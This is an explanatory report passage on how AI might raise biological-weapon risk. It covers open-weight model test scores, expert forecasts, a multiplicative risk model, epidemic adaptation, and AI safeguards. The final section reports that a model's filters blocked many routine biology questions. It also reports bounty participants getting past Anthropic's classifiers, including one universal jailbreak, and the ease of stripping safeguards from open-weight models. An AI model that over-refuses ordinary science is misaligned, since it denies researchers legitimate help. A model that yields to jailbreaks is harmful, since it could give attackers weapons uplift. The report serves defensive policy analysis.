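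Companies can also redefine the thresholds they test against. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more precise, but the threshold also seems harder to meet, so a finding that a model falls short of it may be less reassuring than before.

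### Models that anyone can download

The developer of a hosted model such as Claude can monitor its use and block accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer loses that control on release. Researchers value open-weight models because they can inspect them and run them without depending on a company.

The best open-weight models now match or exceed recent closed ones on some biology tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares 13 open-weight models. On the VCT's text-only questions, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and Reflection's own Beam scored 52%, while experts scored 21.1%. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, Kimi K3 scored 59.3%, slightly above the 56.2% SecureBio recorded for GPT-5.5 in April. RAND also found that the open-weight models it tested were about as capable as the leading closed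 ones, and that their safeguards cannot be relied on to prevent misuse.

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information from a model as one small step towards an attack. But the developer can't watch for that step when someone uses a downloaded model.

Reflection rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, although Beam scored more than twice as well as the experts on the VCT. Under Reflection's rules, "Limited" means that Beam adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models, whereas OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can help a novice do. The two companies could therefore give the same model very different ratings. Reflection's comparison is reasonable for a decision about a single release, since an attacker could download another model instead. But if every developer makes the same comparison, each new model can be rated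 as adding negligible risk while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

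## How are test results turned into a probability of catastrophe?

A laboratory trial can measure how many novices succeed with an AI system's help, but governments and AI companies also want to know how much that help raises the probability of an epidemic. Researchers estimate this either by asking experts and skilled forecasters for a probability, or by splitting an attack into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results. Both methods rely heavily on judgement, because no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic.

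### Asking experts for a number

The largest survey of this kind appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Respondents then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI had reached various levels. These are some of the experts' medians:

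| Assumption | Chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus is a far greater achievement than answering written questions about laboratory problems, yet the median expert thought it slightly less dangerous. The gap is small and may be noise, but it suggests that respondents meant "several times higher than now" in both cases and did not distinguish finely between the capabilities.

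The safeguards remove about 90% of the added risk. They include a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders, and protection against "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's restrictions. The scenario also requires developers to keep the parameters of their most advanced models private. Capable open-weight models are already available, so the 0.4% applies to a world with stricter rules than the present one.

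### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity also covered pathogens. The organisers asked the questions about catastrophe and extinction in separate surveys, without group discussion, in case written arguments gave someone dangerous ideas. The institute reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8%. That figure is not comparable with the 0.3% a year, because its threshold is about 800 million deaths rather than 100,000.

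Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that the median biorisk expert put the chance of extinction from any pathogen, natural or engineered, by 2100 at 1.01%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.012%, less than one-eightieth of the experts' figure. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some experts through groups that work on existential risk. The experts' higher figure may therefore reflect who took part.

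The two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory accidents and attacks by states or terrorists. Williams suggests that some participants had not connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a route they were not asked about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

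Forecasters also disagreed about what counted as a past case. Some included attempted attacks, but most counted only attacks that had caused as many deaths as the question specified. This stricter count gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions about biological weapons, so the forecasters who used it had to base their estimates on arguments about technology and motives.

### Multiplying six factors

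An explicit model forces the forecaster to connect the total with its parts. Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI does this for "lone wolf" attackers, meaning one to five people who act without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people, a tenth of the institute's threshold. His formula is:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × practical success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

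He compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two tests. In the first, a trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus. In the second, it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Arrows in the table mark the inputs that change, and the last row is the product of the rows above it.

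| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
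| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

Of today's 20 million science graduates, 1% could make a virus, and 26% of those could also obtain materials and avoid the police, which leaves 52,000 people. If 0.03 per million of them attempt an attack each year, the world should see one attack about every 640 years. A fifth of attacks start an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic from this group is 0.03%.

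The three groups' risks add up to 0.16% a year now and 1.14% with AI. Righetti also ran simulations that drew each factor from a range of values, and got 0.15% and 1.05% (rounded to 1.0% in his abstract). Biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk today, while science graduates account for 60% of it in the AI scenario.

Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but the calculation treats those numbers as success rates.

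### Where the inputs come from

The number of people is the best-supported input, because Righetti could start from American records of degrees and wealth and scale them up to the world. For the chance of laboratory success, he found one published estimate of 55–75% for highly skilled people, while answers to the institute's survey implied about 11% for biologists. He settled on 20%. He also assumed that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. Under that assumption, most would stop within months, and AI would have to speed up the work a great deal to change the overall success rate.

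To estimate the chance of practical success, he looked at other crimes. Terrorists who sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons obtained them in 263 of 581 recorded attempts, but individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48. He raised these rates because a person able to make a virus is probably also better than average at avoiding mistakes.

The weakest input is willingness, or how often people would attempt an attack. The estimate was about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates when based on past plots, and about 0.1 when based on a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents. Survey answers ranged up to 100, so high that Righetti thought some respondents must have misread the question. Published evidence cannot narrow this range, though secret files held by the police might.

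The chance that an attack starts an epidemic depends partly on whether anyone already knows of a suitable pathogen. Survey respondents were split between those confident that such a pathogen exists and those confident that it does not. Righetti's 20% falls between these views and reasonably expresses his own uncertainty, but few people in either group would choose it.

### Changing one input at a time

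Suppose everything in the AI scenario stays the same except the share of science graduates who would try an attack:

| Would try, per million a year | Yearly chance of an epidemic, all groups |
|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.5% |
| 0.06 (Righetti's figure) | 1.1% |
| 0.6 | 7% |

All three values are reasonable on Righetti's account. His 90% range for this group today is 0.003 to 0.3, and the table doubles both ends of that range, just as he doubles his central estimate.

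If laboratory success among science graduates rose from 1% to 11% and nothing else changed, the total risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.47%, about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from assuming that AI also doubles biologists' success rate, raises everyone else's tenfold, and doubles the number of people outside biology who are willing to try. A trial on science graduates would not test these assumptions. Help with attack plans adds nothing to the total because Righetti assumed it would roughly cancel out the lower average ability of the extra people who could now make a virus.

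### How many deaths does the model imply?

Righetti's headline is 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing by the extra probability gives the number of deaths in each epidemic:

12,000 / (1.0% − 0.15%) ≈ 1.4 million

But his table lists 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which would mean about 21,000 extra deaths a year. The figures probably differ because he reports the median of his simulations rather than the mean. Few people die in most simulations, but the toll in a few is enormous, which raises the mean without changing the median.

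This matters because "expected deaths" normally means the average. Righetti's 90% range for today's risk runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, so on his own assumptions the average is probably several times the 2,000 he reports. It would be about four times that figure if the results followed a lognormal curve, a common choice for lopsided quantities.

The figures above come from the full report. In GovAI's web summary, the yearly probability would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths. The summary presents these probabilities as the author's own conclusion, but they match the combined medians of the 11 people who reviewed the model, six experts and five superforecasters.

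The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before giving their estimates, so their agreement with him is weaker support than it looks. For several inputs, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. Righetti's 0.15% is compatible with the experts' 0.3%, which also covers accidents, states and larger groups, but the two figures do not confirm each other, because he used the institute's survey to help choose his model's inputs.

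### How the forecasters did

Nobody can yet score a forecast about epidemics in 2028, but some of the forecasters also predicted what AI would be able to do. Most respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with SecureBio. AI had probably also reached the survey's threshold for long written questions about biological threats.

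Taken literally, the survey then implied that the risk had risen to 1.5%, but a later survey suggests that experts did not raise their estimates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the threshold. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different samples, and some respondents may not have heard about o3. But people are often bad at predicting how they will react to news. Someone who imagined AI beating virologists by early 2026 may also have imagined other dramatic changes that did not happen.

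The later survey's main purpose was to predict the results of the Active Site trial. Respondents forecast the share of novices in each group who would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Superforecasters came closest to both results, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between theirs and the virologists', though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists did worst on the success rates but expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, an increase of a third, while the superforecasters expected success to double. So the virologists' largest mistake was thinking novices were much more capable than they were.

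Forecasters had therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people in the lab. Both errors matter for the 1.5% estimate, which assumed that a model able to match virologists on the test would make an attack substantially easier. The trial is only partial evidence against that assumption, because it did not test whether LLMs would help a trained biologist.

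### Revising the risk after the trial

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A small revision is reasonable, because novices' laboratory skill is only one part of the risk. Respondents also gave estimates for a hypothetical repeat trial in 2026 in which 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. Their median estimate was 0.7%, roughly double the original, even though LLMs made novices five times as likely to succeed in this scenario. Similarly, in Righetti's model, an elevenfold rise in science graduates' success roughly triples the total.

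Estimates also moved closer together in the second round, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

If the trial were repeated with newer models, the median forecast was that 7% of novices with LLMs would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Both figures are far below the 27% that respondents first predicted for 2025. Respondents may have lowered their forecasts too much, since the trial was small and newer models give better advice.

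Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. This range measures how closely the forecasters agreed, not how predictable the trial's result is. If the true success rate were 7%, chance alone would typically move the result by about two people in either direction.

### What such small probabilities can support

These estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a risk of 0.2% from one of 0.3%. Before the trial, a quarter of the respondents in the later survey put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The median summarizes these widely differing answers, so a fall of a third in the median is not evidence that the risk itself has fallen by a third. If 2028 passes without a catastrophe, that won't show which estimate was right either.

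The estimates are more useful for deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, following the US disaster agency FEMA, so an epidemic that killed 1.4 million people would cost about $12 trillion in lives alone. A safeguard costing $100 million a year would then pay for itself if it lowered the yearly probability of such an epidemic by about 0.0008 percentage points. That reduction is roughly 0.5% of the risk if Righetti's estimate for today is right, and 5% if the true risk is ten times lower. A government could reasonably adopt an effective safeguard at that price without knowing which risk estimate is correct.

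A measure that costs $10 billion a year is a harder choice because it would have to remove more than half of today's estimated risk to be worthwhile, but only about 8% of the risk in the AI scenario. The decision depends on how much AI helps attackers and how many people want to attack, the two things most uncertain in the surveys and the model.

Some measures work without an answer to either question. In Righetti's formula, halving the deaths in each epidemic saves as many lives as halving the number of attackers, and it doesn't require finding the attackers.

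## Can people and institutions adapt fast enough to an engineered epidemic?

Vaccines, respirators and cleaner indoor air save lives in an epidemic no matter who started it or what tools they used. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures "adaptation" because they reduce the harm from an AI capability while taking its existence and spread as given. Safeguards inside an AI model don't count as adaptation, because they change what the model will do or who can use it.

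### The adaptation buffer

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events in which a capability is developed, spreads and is used, causing a first harm and then a wider impact. Adaptation can break this chain in three places. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier for the user, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Their examples concern elections, cyberattacks and AI decision-makers. For a biological attack, checks on DNA orders would be avoidance, respirators that prevent the first infections would be defence, and vaccines developed after the outbreak would be a remedy.

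They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Adaptation can be very slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". She argues that the buffer always runs out because any fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reproduce. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous level of biological skill from spreading would therefore have to police smaller and smaller developers.

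Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities and by forecasting them earlier so that adaptation can start sooner. She warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly.

The buffer seems to have run out already for written laboratory advice, since anyone can download a model that outscores expert virologists on the VCT. No trial has yet shown that AI can give a novice enough practical help to get through a whole project, so the buffer for that kind of help may not have begun.

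The gap between the best closed models and those available to everyone is now a few months at most, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). A government can order masks in that time, but it cannot build a vaccine factory or refit the ventilation in every school, so most of the useful preparation would have to start before anyone had demonstrated the danger.

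### Does biology favour the attacker?

Amodei argues that a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely fast, much of the damage will happen first. He supports better vaccines, protective equipment and air disinfection, and accepts that future technology could give defenders the advantage. Until then, he wants to rely mainly on prevention, including safeguards on AI models. But safeguards on Anthropic's models don't stop an attacker from using a model downloaded from somewhere else.

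The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines, for example, a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion using simple materials. He hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual, no authority can reliably stop every state, and among billions of people a few will want destruction.

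Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true. He considers near-total surveillance and much stronger global government as remedies, and recognises that a tyrant could use both. Whether a technology is a black ball depends on the defences against it. Engineered pathogens would not qualify if cheap measures could stop them from spreading.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, is best known for arguing that AI will transform the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They do not rely on that argument when discussing misuse, and they point out in the 2026 essay that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

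They argue that an attacker who gets advice from AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out a biological attack, and that governments can make these harder to acquire now. Such measures also work against attackers who never use AI. Relying instead on keeping AI models away from attackers creates a single point of failure, since one leak or one cheaper training method could give them access.

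They also draw on the history of computer security. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and defenders caught up through better software, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. The comparison is less encouraging for biology, because nobody can vaccinate millions of people overnight, the way a company can send a software fix to millions of machines.

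Steven Pinker expects biological attacks to be rare and usually to fail. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that advances in biology also help defenders, who far outnumber attackers, identify pathogens and make vaccines.

Much of the disagreement is about how many attempts there will be. If defences contain 99% of attempts, a single attempt has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Pinker expects very few attempts, so strong but imperfect defences would be enough. Amodei and Bostrom worry that so many people could become able to engineer an epidemic that one of them would eventually get past the defences.

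### What happens when both sides invest more

AI could make attackers and defenders more capable at the same time. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who benefits when both sides' investments grow together. In its models of ground invasions and searches for software flaws, this growth favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

The software model is the simpler of the two. A system has *N* unknown flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and repairs *D*. As long as neither number exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to be left with this many usable flaws:

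*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender always find equal numbers. On average, the attacker is left with 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, which helps the attacker. Later the defender has repaired nearly all the flaws, so few of those the attacker finds are still usable.

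Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A fully defended point is safe.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does real harm if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, then on average 10 missiles out of 100 get through, and 100 out of 1,000, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides build more.

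Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. Outbreak response looks rather like missile defence, since health workers have to contain each outbreak separately and will sometimes fail. Clean air and widespread immunity look more like repairing software flaws, because they protect the same people against many attacks. Defenders also only need to protect enough people for the epidemic to shrink. Investing in general protection therefore seems more likely to eventually favour the defender than investing in response teams alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because a pathogen, unlike a missile, multiplies after its release.

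We can't tell from the history of war whether new technology favours attack or defence. Death rates in conflict show no clear long-run trend, and some people infer that the balance between the two rarely changes. Cullen O'Keefe objects in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024) that deaths in conflict do not measure that balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, are much easier to use than to stop, yet they have killed nobody in war since 1945.

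### A race between doublings

Suppose an epidemic has infected 100 people and the total doubles every five days. After *t* days it has infected:

100 × 2^(*t*/5)

If an epidemic starts with 100 infections and the total doubles every five days, it reaches about 100 million after 100 days, or 20 doublings. If people halve the growth rate from the start, the total doubles only ten times and reaches about 100,000. This prevents 99.9% of the infections, whereas halving the number of people infected at the start would prevent only 50%.

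The table shows what happens if people halve the growth rate later.

| Day on which growth slows | Infected by day 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 400,000 |
| 40 | 1.6 million |
| 60 | 6.6 million |
| Never | 100 million |

Every ten days of delay doubles the final total, so a modest measure started immediately can save more people than a stronger one started late.

An epidemic's growth rate can be halved without halving the number of people each patient infects. In the simplest epidemic model, the daily growth rate is (*R* − 1)/*L*, where *R* is the average number of people each patient infects and *L* is the number of days a patient stays infectious. If *L* is ten days and cases double every five days, *R* is about 2.4. Cutting transmission by 29% lowers *R* to 1.7 and halves the growth rate, while cutting it by 58% stops the growth.

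The model leaves out several things that slow a real epidemic. Many small outbreaks die out by chance, because most patients infect nobody and a few infect many. People become immune, which matters little when 100 million of the world's 8 billion have had the disease but could matter a lot within a single city. People also avoid one another when frightened.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. An attack might start in several cities at once, which would make tracing contacts much harder. Defenders also detect the epidemic late. If the first deaths come three weeks after infection, the total number of infections has grown about 18-fold by then.

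### How fast did the world adapt to COVID-19?

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer in an American trial received a vaccine 65 days later, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome's publication. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

Some of that speed came from luck and earlier work. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which part of the virus a vaccine should target. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. By autumn the virus was so common that the trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups.

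Even so, most of the deaths came after the vaccine was ready. When Britain authorised it, countries had confirmed about 1.5 million of the 7 million deaths they have now recorded. The World Health Organization's estimates of excess deaths show the same pattern, with about 4.5 million in 2020 and 10.4 million in 2021. More contagious variants had appeared, and it took until about November 2021, eleven months after the first authorisation, for half the world's population to receive a dose.

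Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved differ widely, but even the lowest is in the millions. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, estimated 14.4 million in the first year, or 19.8 million after allowing for unrecorded deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, estimated only 2.5 million by late 2024, partly because they assumed that the virus killed a smaller share of those it infected. Watson and colleagues also assumed that people would have taken no extra precautions without a vaccine, which is doubtful.

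People changed their behaviour much faster than companies could make vaccines. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used mobile phone records to compare American businesses on either side of local borders where the rules differed. Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them, because most people had stayed away by choice. Forecasts that ignore this response will be too high, as the Ebola projection for Liberia was. But people also relax when cases fall, and the virus then spreads again.

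New Zealand's response to COVID-19 shows how much government action can reduce deaths. The country closed its border in March 2020, eliminated the virus and kept it rare until most adults had been vaccinated. By the end of 2021 it had recorded about 50 deaths among 5 million people, or 10 per million, compared with roughly 2,400 per million in the United States. New Zealand was helped by being a remote island and having weeks of warning. A country where an attacker released a pathogen would have no such warning, and remoteness would not keep the pathogen out.

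At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with about three in four in rich countries. Watson and colleagues estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had reached the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by then. The pandemic supports Pinker's claim that biology helps defenders, since scientists designed a vaccine within weeks, but it also supports Amodei's claim, since millions of people died before they could get one.

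### Vaccines in 100 days

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research, proposed having vaccines ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, and the G7 governments backed the goal. Barnsley and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Global Health*, estimated that meeting that goal for COVID-19 would have prevented 8.3 million deaths in the first year of vaccination, or 11 million if manufacturing and delivery had also been better.

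The main obstacle is now testing the vaccine rather than designing it. The first volunteer received a dose of a COVID vaccine on day 65, but the main Pfizer trial alone ran for 105 days before the company announced its first results. To meet the goal, regulators would have to authorise a vaccine based on evidence about its safety and the immune response, relying on what they already knew about vaccines for similar viruses. CEPI therefore wants to develop and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance.

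Preparation can speed up the response to an outbreak. In 2025, Uganda began a trial of a vaccine against the Sudan species of Ebola four days after declaring an outbreak, because researchers already had doses. Health workers ended the outbreak after 14 confirmed and probable cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked.

Preparation of this kind helps least against an unfamiliar pathogen, and even some familiar ones are hard to vaccinate against. Scientists have worked on HIV for four decades without producing an effective vaccine. The 100 days also end when a vaccine is authorised, and nearly everyone is still unprotected at that point. A fast vaccine therefore helps much more if other measures slow the epidemic in the meantime. In the example above, 100 million people would have had the disease by the end of the 100 days if nothing had slowed it, but only 100,000 if people had halved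 the growth rate from the beginning.

### Respirators and cleaner air

Respirators and air cleaning work even when no one knows which pathogen is spreading, and air cleaning that is already running protects the people in a building before doctors notice the first case.

A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters out at least 94 or 95% of fine particles, depending on the standard. It protects less in everyday use because people wear it loosely or take it off. Suppose, as an invented example, that it halves both the infectious particles an infected wearer breathes out and those a healthy wearer breathes in. If people wear one during a share *p* of their contacts, transmission falls to (1 − 0.5*p*)² of its normal level. At 80% use, transmission falls by 64%, which is enough to shrink the epidemic in the example. At 40% use, it falls by 36%, and the epidemic keeps growing but doubles every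 13 days instead of every five.

Real results have been smaller. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) raised mask wearing from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID infections fell by about 9%. The villagers wore cloth and surgical masks, which leak more than respirators, and people catch many infections at home, where few wear a mask. A deadlier disease might persuade more people to wear better masks, if enough were available. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a full pandemic.

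Cleaner air requires less cooperation. If air mixes evenly in a room, a common formula for the chance of infection is:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*k*/*Q*)

Here *Q* is the supply of clean air, and *k* depends on how much virus the infected people breathe out and how long the others stay. If the chance of infection is 20%, six times as much clean air lowers it to about 4%. The formula doesn't cover people talking face to face, who breathe one another's air before it mixes with the rest of the room's air.

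Fans and filters can supply the clean air, as can ultraviolet lamps, which disable microbes. Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima, Peru, to guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35% of the animals without ultraviolet lamps and 9.5% with lamps near the ward's ceiling. Newer "far-UVC" lamps use a wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they can shine on an occupied room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that these lamps removed 98% of airborne bacteria in a room-sized test chamber.

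Trials in ordinary buildings have shown weaker results. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested ultraviolet air cleaners in Australian care homes and found no clear reduction in their main measure of respiratory infections, although a secondary analysis suggested a modest one. Residents also meet in rooms without the cleaners, so cleaning the air in part of a building may achieve little. Nobody has yet tested cleaning the indoor air of a whole city. Clean air would do little against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

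### Is the capacity growing or shrinking?

Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, summarise the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." In their 2026 essay, however, he and Kapoor call US resilience policies underwhelming and blame a system in which too many people can block a decision.

Recent American policy gives more reason for doubt. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced plans to shrink its workforce from 82,000 to 62,000. It cancelled about $11 billion in COVID-era grants, many to state and local health departments, although courts blocked some of the cancellations. It also began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna had produced so quickly. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

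The department said the pandemic was over and that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Some of the grants were emergency money that would have ended anyway. But the projects could have shortened the wait for a vaccine in the next pandemic. mRNA vaccines also greatly reduced COVID deaths, even though they often failed to prevent infection.

Other governments have made some progress. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement meant to make access to vaccines fairer, but they postponed its hardest part, the rules for sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines companies develop from them.

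Spending and staff numbers are only indirect measures of how well a country would cope. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their preparedness, ranked the United States first in 2019, but the country then had one of the highest COVID death rates among rich countries. A study of 177 countries by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) found that such scores did not predict infection rates, but trust in government and in other people did. However, when Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for the age of each population and for unrecorded deaths, they found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths, although the United States was an exception.

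*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar set of measures for risks from AI. The measures cover vulnerability (such as poor population health), the capacity to cope with an emergency (such as medical stockpiles), and the capacity to adapt over the longer term (such as screening of DNA orders). A trial run on Australia found weaknesses in stockpiles and screening. It produced no overall score, and there was no standard for judging whether the country's resilience was adequate.

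Measuring how quickly countries responded to real outbreaks avoids part of that problem. Under a target called 7-1-7, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one more day, and complete the first steps of its response within another seven. Bochner and colleagues (2023) examined 41 past outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, and found that 11 met all three deadlines. An epidemic that doubles every five days grows from 100 infections to 800 in those 15 days. If these steps take 45 days instead, the epidemic grows to about 50,000 infections.

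## What can AI-assisted defences do against biological hazards?

Someone who wanted AI's help with a biological attack would first have to get past the AI model's safeguards, and then past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. If the attack went ahead, laboratories would have to detect the outbreak, investigators would look for its source, and drug companies would start work on vaccines and treatments. AI can help defenders at each stage, though mostly with the work they do at a computer.

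### Model safeguards and vetted users

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also use classifiers, separate AI systems that read a conversation and block it if the subject looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying and none succeeded, but that version also refused many harmless questions. Anthropic then opened a less restrictive version to the public, with questions about chemical weapons. Four of 339 people got through every level within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

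Stricter filters hinder ordinary science. Claude Fable 5 blocked many routine biology questions when Anthropic released it, and an update in August 2026 cut those false blocks by about 85%, according to the Hindustan Times. Suppose, for illustration, that one biology question in a million comes from an attacker and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter would block about 10,000 harmless questions for each one an attacker asks, and an 85% cut would still leave about 1,500.

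Developers can partly avoid this problem by giving vetted users more access. Anthropic began doing so for life scientists in September 2026, and OpenAI has a similar programme, Rosalind Biodefense, for government partners and developers of pandemic-preparedness tools. But people can lie about who they are to pass the vetting. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which its models might have supported work on biological weapons. The company linked such work to state actors who routinely evade its access controls. It also said that intent was hard to judge and that the cases did not show an imminent threat.

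Vetting can also approve the wrong person. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, an army biodefence researcher, would have passed most checks.

None of these safeguards reliably protects an open-weight model. RAND found that removing safeguards from such models was very easy and cheap, and its researcher Steph Guerra doubts that anyone will make them tamper-proof. The experts who expected safeguards to remove most of AI's added risk had assumed that developers would keep their most advanced models private.

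### Checking orders for DNA

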